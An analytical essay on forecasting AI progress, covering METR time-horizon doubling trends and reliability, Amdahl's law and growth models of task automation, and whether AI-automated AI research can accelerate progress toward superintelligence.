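The agent in the last row would have a 50% horizon of more than a thousand working years, which is too long for anyone to measure. The middle row is easier to interpret, because under a constant hazard each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate. An agent that succeeds on 99% of year-long tasks fails about once per 200,000 hours of human work.

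If today's horizon is really twice as long as the forecaster thinks, the wait is one doubling time shorter than forecast, however distant the target. An estimate of the doubling time that is 10% too short makes every forecast wait 10% too short, so the error in years is larger for more distant targets.

### How fast horizons have grown

The best-known doubling time is seven months, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives as the 2019 to 2025 trend in the data METR released in March 2025. That figure is now out of date. Growth at that rate from 59 minutes in early 2025 would have led to a horizon of about three hours a year later, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

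AI time horizons were already doubling faster by then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

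For the November update, METR kept its basic method but added more open-ended tasks, and others that it estimated would take people far longer than any in the original set. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

Uncertainty in those estimates has little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would change the 20-month wait by two months at most.

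METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. METR's figures would then understate how long an ordinary professional needs for those tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the measured trend. Errors that affect recent models more than earlier ones also change the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical error whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

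Extrapolating the trend also assumes that every doubling is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so some of the growth before 2025 may have required little improvement in ability. This can't explain the growth since then, because the best agent had already reached hour-long tasks.

### Forecasts overtaken by results

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps including an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

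Cotra then made the opposite mistake with her median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this a little in case the recent, faster pace was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Her median implies a doubling time of about five months. The same calculation with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 46 hours, which is above her 80th percentile.

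When METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, Cotra was more impressed by the raw results than by the estimate, which was uncertain. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By March she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. Going from 12 hours to 100 would take three doublings in ten months, only slightly faster than the recent trend.

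*METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far, but a doubling time fitted to a long series of models would barely change if progress slowed only in the last few.

### The same models on other work

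A forecaster can get the trend right and still get the date wrong by applying it to a different kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in March 2026 the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas the author had expected it to be four times. On such work an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes them, so a mistake rarely ruins the result.

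The author tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task, they made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of work. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

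Redwood Research also expected a very large gap between the 50% and 90% success horizons. It forecast that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. For example, a 50% horizon of two working years would be about 170 times a 90% horizon of three working days. A constant failure hazard gives a ratio of 7, and the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 23, so even the more pessimistic curve may underestimate how long high reliability will take on these tasks.

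Horizons on everyday work inside AI companies look much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents are changing the company's research. Naam used Epoch AI's index of general capability to project an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The estimates from company data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's, so the projection was 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when each company's models are compared with projections for those same models.

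Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If the failure hazard is constant on the possible tasks, the 80% horizon is 3.7 times shorter when 15% of all tasks are impossible than when none are, and 18 times shorter when 19% are. A small increase in the share of impossible tasks can therefore look like a large loss of ability. Impossible tasks would not by themselves explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

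At 3.6 months per doubling, a 20-fold difference in horizons means a delay of 16 months, and a 33-fold difference means 18 months. These delays assume that horizons grow equally fast on both kinds of work. The 12-minute horizon would reach 40 hours in 2.3 years if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in 4.5 years if it doubled every seven months.

There are good reasons to expect the slower pace for work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, though it had little data for that measure from before the speed-up. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Redwood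 Research thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general skill as an agent.

Some of this work has no measured trend. When METR asked models to design evaluations, their success rate was zero, so there is no time horizon to extrapolate.

### When length hardly matters

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* covers a much wider range of work than METR does. It tests 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the work rated each response from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept it without edits. The April 2026 version used over 17,000 ratings and projected 80% to 95% success on most text tasks by 2029. The July revision used over 60,000 ratings and projects the 88% to 97% by 2030 mentioned earlier.

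*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* found that the models' success barely depended on how long a task takes people. On the curve fitted to all the models together, the success rate falls from 63% for one-hour tasks to 57% for ten-hour tasks. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, it would fall from 63% to 15% over the same range. In about half of the job families, there was no statistically significant decline.

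Progress in these data looks fast or slow depending on the measure. The task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, but failure rates took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both can be true because success hardly falls with task length, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which models succeed 50% of the time.

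On METR's curve with a slope of 1, success on one fixed task rises from 20% to 80% over four doublings of the horizon, which take 14 months at the current pace. The same rise takes 34 doublings on the workers' curve, or nearly eight years at 2.7 months each. A forecaster can therefore infer little about automation from a doubling time without also knowing the slope.

Frontier models had reached a success rate of about 70% on 90-minute tasks by the third quarter of 2025. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, the success rate will reach 99% in about 2036. The researchers regard their projections as a fast scenario because limits on computing or slower improvement in algorithms could slow progress.

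Several differences between the two studies could explain the slopes:

- **Dependent steps.** In a program, one wrong step can break everything after it. A long report may simply have more sections, and a weak one doesn't spoil the others. The researchers show that the slope can be read as a measure of how many steps depend on earlier ones.
- **Scoring.** METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer. A manager may accept a memo with small flaws, and may also reject a short one for its tone.
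- **Human times.** METR timed people on many of its tasks, whereas the workers reported how long the tasks usually take. Errors in those reports would make length look less important than it is.
- **Selection.** The study kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This leaves out much of the work where AI would fail completely.

Pooling strong and weak models is probably not why the curve is flat, because it stayed about as flat or became flatter when the researchers adjusted for differences between models. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved on older ones about equally at all lengths. The first explanation seems the most important, which suggests using METR's trend for long projects in which an agent works alone, and the workers' ratings for separate pieces of writing and analysis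 that somebody will read.

### Do horizons have to grow faster than exponentially?

The waits calculated from METR's trend assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that later doublings will probably come faster. Their best-known argument is that human-level AI should be able to do tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would have no upper limit. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace is still finite at every date, so growth must become faster than exponential before AI can reach human level.

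The simplest way to model this is to let each doubling take d times as long as the one before. If the first takes D, then n doublings take

D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

When d is below 1, the total never exceeds D / (1 − d), however large n is. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the 40-hour agent needs this many months:

| Target | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 20 | 17 | 14 |
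| 2,000 hours, 99%, constant failure hazard | 42 | 28 | 20 |
| 2,000 hours, 99%, Weibull with shape 0.6 | 57 | 33 | 22 |
| Any length | never | 45 | 24 |

The nearest target moves by a few months, but the distant ones move by years. The required reliability also matters much less, because the extra doublings it adds come last, when doublings are quick. In one AI Futures Project model, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a faster set of inputs, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

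Hilton replies in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that an infinite horizon is a poor abstraction because it assumes perfect reliability. An AI that succeeded on 99% of million-year tasks would have only a 90% chance of completing ten of them in a row. Any failure hazard above zero gives a finite horizon. One forecaster on the other side called this the main argument against infinite horizons, but still found it odd that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail once tasks reach some length.

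A Redwood Research author argues that the hazard might fall very quickly because an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep going indefinitely. The author thinks that on easily checked software, the length of time agents can work is already growing much faster than exponentially. Hilton's point still applies to an agent that misses one mistake in a thousand. But cutting the failure hazard a thousandfold is equivalent to about ten doublings of the time horizon, and a single improvement in checking might bring most of them at once.

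Much of the dispute is about how to define human-level AI. METR measures an agent's success rate, and people's success rates also fall on longer tasks, so AI could outperform people at every task length while its 50% horizon was still finite. If human level means outperforming people at every length, it corresponds to some unknown finite horizon, which steady exponential growth could reach. Someone could also start from steady growth and conclude that human-level AI is far away.

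The second argument for faster growth is that further increases in task length seem to require fewer new skills. A ten-hour programming task often needs planning and bug-hunting that a one-hour task doesn't, but it is hard to name a skill needed for a ten-million-year project but not for a million-year one. Hilton disagrees because somebody would have to combine the longer project's ten intricate parts. He adds that training an AI on tasks twice as long should take about twice as much computing power, because feedback comes half as often. Exponential growth in computing power would then produce exponential growth in horizons.

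Cotra makes a similar argument about task lengths that matter sooner. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but they routinely share a month's work. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and split projects of any size among the rest. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But it might work for many software projects, and agents would then get from 80-hour to 2,000-hour tasks in much less time than 4.6 ordinary doublings would take.

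The doubling time has fallen from about 210 days to 110, which fits faster-than-exponential growth and a temporary boost equally well. Hilton argued in 2025 that a single new technique can speed up a trend for a while, and that we can't infer from one such episode how often others will follow. He advised forecasting one year ahead from the last year's data and five years ahead from the last five. By that rule, the recent doubling time suits the 20-month forecast, while the forecasts for 99% success should give more weight to the slower long-run pace.

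This will take time to settle, even with more data. If d is 0.92, a year of growth would shorten the doubling time from 3.6 months to 2.7. That change is hard to detect when the confidence interval for one model runs from 5 to 66 hours.

Progress in mathematics has since made Hilton less sure of his position. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who had noticed that the time mathematicians needed for the problems AI could solve grew about tenfold each year, from five seconds to a minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes for an olympiad problem. The next step would be about 15 hours, far less than a Millennium Prize Problem takes. Brown expected AI to solve one of those in perhaps 2028, but it did so in 2026. If careful measurement confirmed the break in the trend, Hilton would count it as substantial evidence against his assumption that human working time grows in step with what AI training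 requires.

A reader replied that Epoch AI's mathematics scores show no obvious acceleration, apart from a possible jump with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hilton lists selection as a problem for any such measurement. Announcements cover the open problems that AI has solved, which may suit it unusually well. A fair estimate of the horizon would also have to count the problems of similar difficulty on which AI failed.

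## What happens to output while some subtasks remain?

For years before AI reaches human-level performance, it will do much of the work while people do the rest. Output can rise a great deal in that period. Suppose a report takes a worker 100 hours, and AI takes over subtasks that used to fill 90 of them. If the AI works instantly, the worker finishes a report every ten hours and produces ten times as many. In general, if f is the share of working time that the automated subtasks used to take, output per worker rises by a factor of

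1 / (1 − f).

The factor is 2 when f is 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. This is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

The formula uses shares of time, not shares of tasks. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill 89% of an actuary's time, as in the earlier example, output would rise by a factor of 9. Those tasks are 37% of the list, and putting 37% into the formula would give a factor of only 1.6.

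Real machines take time too. If AI does its subtasks m times as fast as a person, and the worker has to wait for it, the factor becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/m).

| Share of work automated (f) | Instant AI | AI 100 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.98 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |

The AI's speed has little effect on output while people still do half the work. Once 99% of the work is automated, speed matters more than further automation, because an AI that works m times as fast as people can raise output at most m-fold.

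### Steady growth from a constant hazard

If every subtask has the same automation hazard r, the share left to people after t years is exp(−rt). With instant AI, output per worker is one divided by that share, so it grows as

exp(rt).

Output grows exponentially at the hazard rate r. At a hazard of 10% a year, AI automates fewer subtasks each decade, but output still grows 2.7-fold per decade because each later subtask frees a larger share of the worker's remaining time. For example, when two equal subtasks are left, automating one doubles output.

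More generally, the growth rate of output at any moment equals the average hazard of the remaining subtasks, weighted by the time they take. Growth therefore slows when subtasks with higher hazards tend to be automated first (sorting), but not merely because fewer subtasks remain (depletion). The table compares equal hazards of 10% a year with gamma-distributed hazards that have the same mean and a squared coefficient of variation (c) of 1.

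| Years | Automated share, equal hazards | Output | Automated share, unequal hazards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 2.7 | 50% | 2 |
| 20 | 86% | 7.4 | 67% | 3 |
| 30 | 95% | 20 | 75% | 4 |
| 40 | 98% | 55 | 80% | 5 |

With unequal hazards, output rises by the same amount each decade, so its growth rate falls from 10% a year at the start to 2% after 40 years. In the earlier example with two groups of subtasks, with hazards of 50% and 2% a year, growth falls from 26% to 2% a year. Output triples in 20 years, whereas a constant hazard of 26% would multiply it by 180.

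Even when all subtasks have the same hazard rate, output grows smoothly only while many subtasks remain. Once AI can do all but one of a hundred equal subtasks, output stays at 100 times its old level until AI can do the last one, which takes ten years on average.

Steady growth also requires that workers can move to the remaining subtasks. If AI takes over a tester's coding and the tester can't design new tests, the employer saves a salary but doesn't get more finished evaluations. AI also has to stay fast enough. If it works 100 times as fast as a person and the annual hazard is 10%, growth drops to 5% after 46 years, when AI does 99% of the work, and then falls toward zero as output approaches its limit of 100 times its starting level.

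### When the slow tasks become the expensive ones

Amdahl's law assumes that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each subtask. Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace an expensive task with a cheaper one. At σ = 0, they can't replace it at all. At σ = 0.5, if a task's relative price rises by 10%, people use it about 5% less relative to other tasks, so spending on it still goes up. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

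Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this to a whole economy. Capital K (machines, including AI) does a share f of all tasks and labour L does the rest, each spread evenly over its own tasks. Output is then

Y = A × [f × (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A is the general level of technology and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements. Automation has two effects. It spreads the machines over more tasks, and it concentrates the workers on fewer. When machines are so plentiful that only labour limits output, the formula shrinks to

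Y = A × L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)).

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0, output follows Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples output, because people can also make more use of the cheap automated tasks.

The economist William Baumol described the other side of this process in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones take a growing share of spending. Suppose a product needs one hour of a fast-improving task and one hour of a task that never improves. A tenfold gain in the first cuts the total from 2 hours to 1.1, which raises output by 82%. The improved task now accounts for only 9% of the cost, so a second tenfold gain raises output by another 9%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues write the contest between automation and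 cheaper machines as

capital's income / labour's income = (f / (1 − f))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

The first factor grows as machines take over more tasks. The second shrinks as machines become more abundant, because the price of their output falls faster than the amount people buy rises.

Aghion and colleagues then let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which is the constant-hazard model. If A stays fixed, growth settles at

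r / (1 − σ).

At σ = 0.5, a hazard of 1% a year is enough for 2% growth, roughly the long-run American rate. If the economy invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, capital's share of income settles at 35%. People earn the other 65% even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

This balance fails if automation proceeds faster than investment can support. With a hazard of 10% in the same example, growth would have to reach 20% a year, but an economy that invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital each year can sustain only 15%. Machines would then be the scarce input, and nearly all income would go to their owners. The balance also depends on A being constant. In another simulation, A grows by 2% a year and automation is just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Economic growth then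 accelerates for 150 years, until the simulation stops automation.

### When growth explodes

As long as some complementary tasks need people and the automated share stops rising, even unlimited machines give finite output. If machines can do every production task, output is simply A × K, and growth becomes

growth of A + investment rate × A − depreciation rate.

This growth rate rises without limit as technology improves, but is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen if machines also do all research and each idea makes the next easier to find. In the simplest case, the level of technology, A, grows at the rate A^φ. If φ is positive, A becomes infinite after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years, which is 100 years if φ = 0.5 and initial growth is 2%. If new ideas get harder to find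 as the easy ones run out, φ can be zero or negative, and then there is no Type II explosion.

At σ = 1, where tasks are no longer complements in this sense, partial automation can be enough. Let a be the automated share of production tasks, b the automated share of research tasks, and η the percentage by which output rises when ideas increase by 1%. If φ now describes how much existing ideas help research, growth explodes when

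η × b / ((1 − a) × (1 − φ)) > 1.

When a, b and φ all equal one half, this requires η to be greater than one half. The original proof contained an error, but Philip Trammell found a correct one.

Even if AI could do every human task, other things might still limit output, such as the supply of electricity AI needs. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, which has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, with power generation, where the laws of thermodynamics limit efficiency. If an economy needs both, progress in power generation matters more.

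### What seventy years of automation suggest

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure these quantities for the United States. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. In the private business sector, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The implied hazards for the three periods are 1.6%, 1.9% and 1.7% a year, so the constant-hazard model fits this history well if the estimates are right.

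Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. At that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They write growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs of labour and capital) as

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine growth − labour growth).

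The last two terms are the yearly gains in the productivity of machines and of workers at their own tasks. Baseline growth combines workers' gains with any improvement unrelated to particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate it from output per worker, which grew by 2.3% a year after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. By the same formula as in the balanced-growth model, with σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks contributes 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4%. Subtracting this leaves baseline growth of at most −0.1%. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, so machine productivity must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. In the computer sector, where the automation hazard was 4.2%, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

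They estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines would have made the already automated tasks cheaper, but the remaining tasks would have limited output.

These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate were half as high, the guaranteed gap between machines and workers would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The method also assumes that the tasks being automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, but they haven't measured whether it holds.

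### Slow growth from weak links

For the future, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. One version continues the history of the whole private business sector. The other lets machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, gives slightly newer results:

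| | History continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% a year | 13% a year |
| Output per person in 2040, relative to a 2% trend | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Output per person later, relative to the trend | 1.15 times in 2060 | 23.5 times in 2050 |

In the first version, the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold growth down for decades, even though machines did 81% of all tasks in 2023. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. Output looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so nobody could use it to tell them apart during that time. In the second version, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

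The versions differ so much because the hazard lies near a threshold. With the simulation's other inputs, growth eventually explodes if

0.5% + hazard / (1 − σ) > 3%,

where 3% is the initial growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, the hazard has to exceed about 1.75% a year. The historical figure is 1.7%, and the computer sector's is more than twice as high. Small changes in the inputs also matter. In January, with σ at 0.5 and other inputs different too, Jones and Tonetti put output 4% above trend in 2040. When they also made research 25% more productive, the figure rose to 22%.

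Both versions base their pace of automation on past machines. If AI raises the hazard for most human work to 10% a year, as in the examples here, growth will be far above forecasts based on history. The simulations are therefore better evidence that remaining tasks can hold back output than that AI will automate those tasks slowly.

### Can the economy work around the slow tasks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links. One reply to Jones and Tonetti is that tasks can replace each other more easily than they assume. They calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, worth about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

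(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The gain is 19% at σ = 0.3, 50% at σ = 0.5, 238% at σ = 0.75, and infinite at σ = 1.

"Everything else" includes the people who used to do the cognitive work, so this calculation leaves out most of what Amdahl's law includes. If these people all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Retraining office workers as electricians and carers takes years, so the short-run gain may well be closer to 19%.

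The evidence favours a σ below 1. Most studies find that capital and labour are complements, and Jones and Tonetti cite a review with a mean elasticity of 0.3. A more direct test is computers' share of American business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computers became vastly more powerful and took on new uses. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Still, σ may be higher over decades than over a few years, because firms can redesign products to need less of a slow task and rearrange chains of steps so that people check the work less often.

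How far output can grow also depends on how demand shifts. Suppose that care for the elderly takes 10% of all work and only people can do it. If everyone wants care in fixed proportion to everything else, output can't rise more than tenfold. If they want only today's amount of care, output from the other 90% of work can grow without that limit. Even then, GDP growth could slow, because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, and scarce human care might become expensive enough to take up a large share.

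Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that people can keep doing the others without slowing growth. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with later bottlenecks mostly in things like energy, so scarce human labour would no longer matter.

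The distinction between tasks that growth needs and tasks that people want is useful, but the forecast depends mainly on general-purpose robots arriving around 2030. The post bases that date partly on METR's trend in task length, which covers software. An expanding economy would also need construction work such as rewiring renovated buildings, and success at programming is weak evidence about when robots will do that.

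Research might also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, since much of it happens on computers. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else. If AI automated research first, the hazard rates for automating other work could rise long before output changed much.

### New tasks for people

All of these models start with a fixed set of tasks, but people also invent new ones. In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), Acemoglu and Restrepo put tasks on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines can do every task up to a point I, which leaves people the share N − I. Automation moves I forward, while a new task moves N forward and replaces the oldest task, which machines already do. If both points advance at the same speed, people's share of tasks stays constant however many tasks machines take over.

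In the hazard model, as in the earlier example of newly invented subtasks, people's share also levels off. If new tasks replace a share n of all tasks each year, and people do each of them at first, it settles at

n / r.

At Jones and Tonetti's historical hazard of 1.7%, the automated share would stay at its 2023 level of 81% if new tasks replaced only about 0.3% of all tasks a year. Their data can't show whether this has happened, because they asked ChatGPT only for tasks that already existed around 1950. They treat a satellite-guided tractor as a new way to till the soil rather than a new task, and argue that when tasks are complements, an additional task could easily reduce output by adding another weak link.

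In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks are more productive versions of old ones, so output keeps growing even when the automated share of tasks doesn't. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines. This makes further automation less profitable and new work for people more profitable, which restores the balance. But if machines are cheap enough compared with wages, firms have too little reason to create tasks for people, and machines eventually do everything.

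American employment grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of that to faster growth in occupations with new job titles. In 2000, around 70% of software developers had titles that counted as new. This doesn't prove that new tasks caused the growth, since new titles may also appear because an occupation is expanding.

Whether this continues depends on who does the new tasks first. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people, unlike horses when engines replaced them, have an advantage in new and complex work. An AI that could learn a new job as quickly as a person would remove that advantage. If it could do nine out of ten new tasks as soon as they appeared, n would fall to a tenth of its old value, and so would the share of tasks left to people.

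## Can AI that does AI research cancel the slowdown?

When AI takes over part of AI research, software improves faster, so effective compute grows by more log units each year and AI reaches the thresholds of the remaining subtasks sooner. The hazard per log unit stays the same, but the yearly automation hazard rises for all the work that still needs people. That work includes the rest of AI research, so automating some of the research can speed up the automation of the rest.

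Several things work against this loop. The remaining subtasks may be harder, and each improvement to software makes the next one harder to find. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, however quickly AI writes the code.

### A speed-up has to keep growing

A single speed-up shortens the long tail but doesn't remove it. The next table shows how many years it takes until AI can do 90% and 99% of subtasks when their mean hazard at the old pace of progress is 10% a year. The unequal hazards are gamma-distributed with c = 1.

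| Pace of progress | 90%, equal hazards | 99%, equal hazards | 90%, unequal hazards | 99%, unequal hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 23 | 46 | 90 | 990 |
| Doubles once, at the start | 12 | 23 | 45 | 495 |
| Doubles every two years | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10 | 17 |

If the pace doubles once, every wait halves, but going from 90% to 99% with unequal hazards still takes 450 years. That step takes seven years if the pace keeps doubling.

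Diminishing returns make it hard to sustain even the first doubling of the pace of software progress. Suppose that researchers and computing power matter equally, and that a company's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year while its staff doubles. Together these inputs grow 5.2-fold a year, which is just enough to keep software improving at a steady pace. If a one-time boost to researchers' productivity from AI then doubles that pace, half of the extra speed disappears within seven months and less than a third is left after a year, given typical values for the returns to research. To hold the doubled pace, AI has to make researchers another 5.2 times as productive every year. If it does so by taking over tasks, it has to automate 81% of the remaining research work each year.

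The loop supplies some of this hazard itself. In Kwa's model, where people concentrate on the research tasks that AI can't do, suppose that AI already does most tasks and something adds 0.10 to the yearly hazard for the rest. The labour on each remaining task then grows about 10% a year faster. With every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range, this eventually adds 0.033 to the yearly log growth of software, which in turn adds 0.011 to the hazard. So the first round of feedback returns 11% of the original push, the second returns 11% of that, and so on. Adding up the rounds gives

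hazard with the loop = hazard without it / (1 − vα/β),

where v is the hazard per log unit, α is how much extra labour adds to research, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. At the middle values the loop raises the hazard from 0.77 to 0.87, so AI automates 58% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 54%. With the most favourable value of every parameter, the hazard more than quadruples. It would rise without limit only if vα/β reached 1, which it can't do within Kwa's ranges.

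Harder subtasks lower the hazard and also weaken the feedback loop. If v is half as large for the last tasks, each round of feedback also returns half as much, so the hazard drops to 0.41 with the loop included. In this model, the loop speeds up automation of the last tasks but can't cancel a real increase in difficulty.

### Coding, taste and takeoff

A model can give a different result if it assumes AI also gets better at choosing what to research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) includes this ability and has three stages.

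The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters restate METR's time-horizon trend as a function of effective compute and extend it to the horizon they think such an AI needs. Before then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments require both coding labour and computing power, and neither can fully replace the other, so computing power increasingly limits progress as coding gets faster.

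In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, which covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model assumes that the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and quickly later. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the top human's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.

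The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste. If S is the efficiency of the software and nothing else changes, then

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β).

When m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates without any extra computing power. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It doesn't happen with their median parameters, under which each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take 7.4 years. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the first five would take 2.8 years or less. These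 figures leave out growth in computing power, which shortens the doubling times in the full simulations.

The same group's earlier model, for its *AI 2027* scenario, underestimated diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the output of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Correcting this and lowering the estimated help from early AI delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about two years. Adding experiment compute to the model delayed it by another year. In December 2025, the new model gave one of the forecasters a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages. The model also gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the automated coder, which he raised to 30%.

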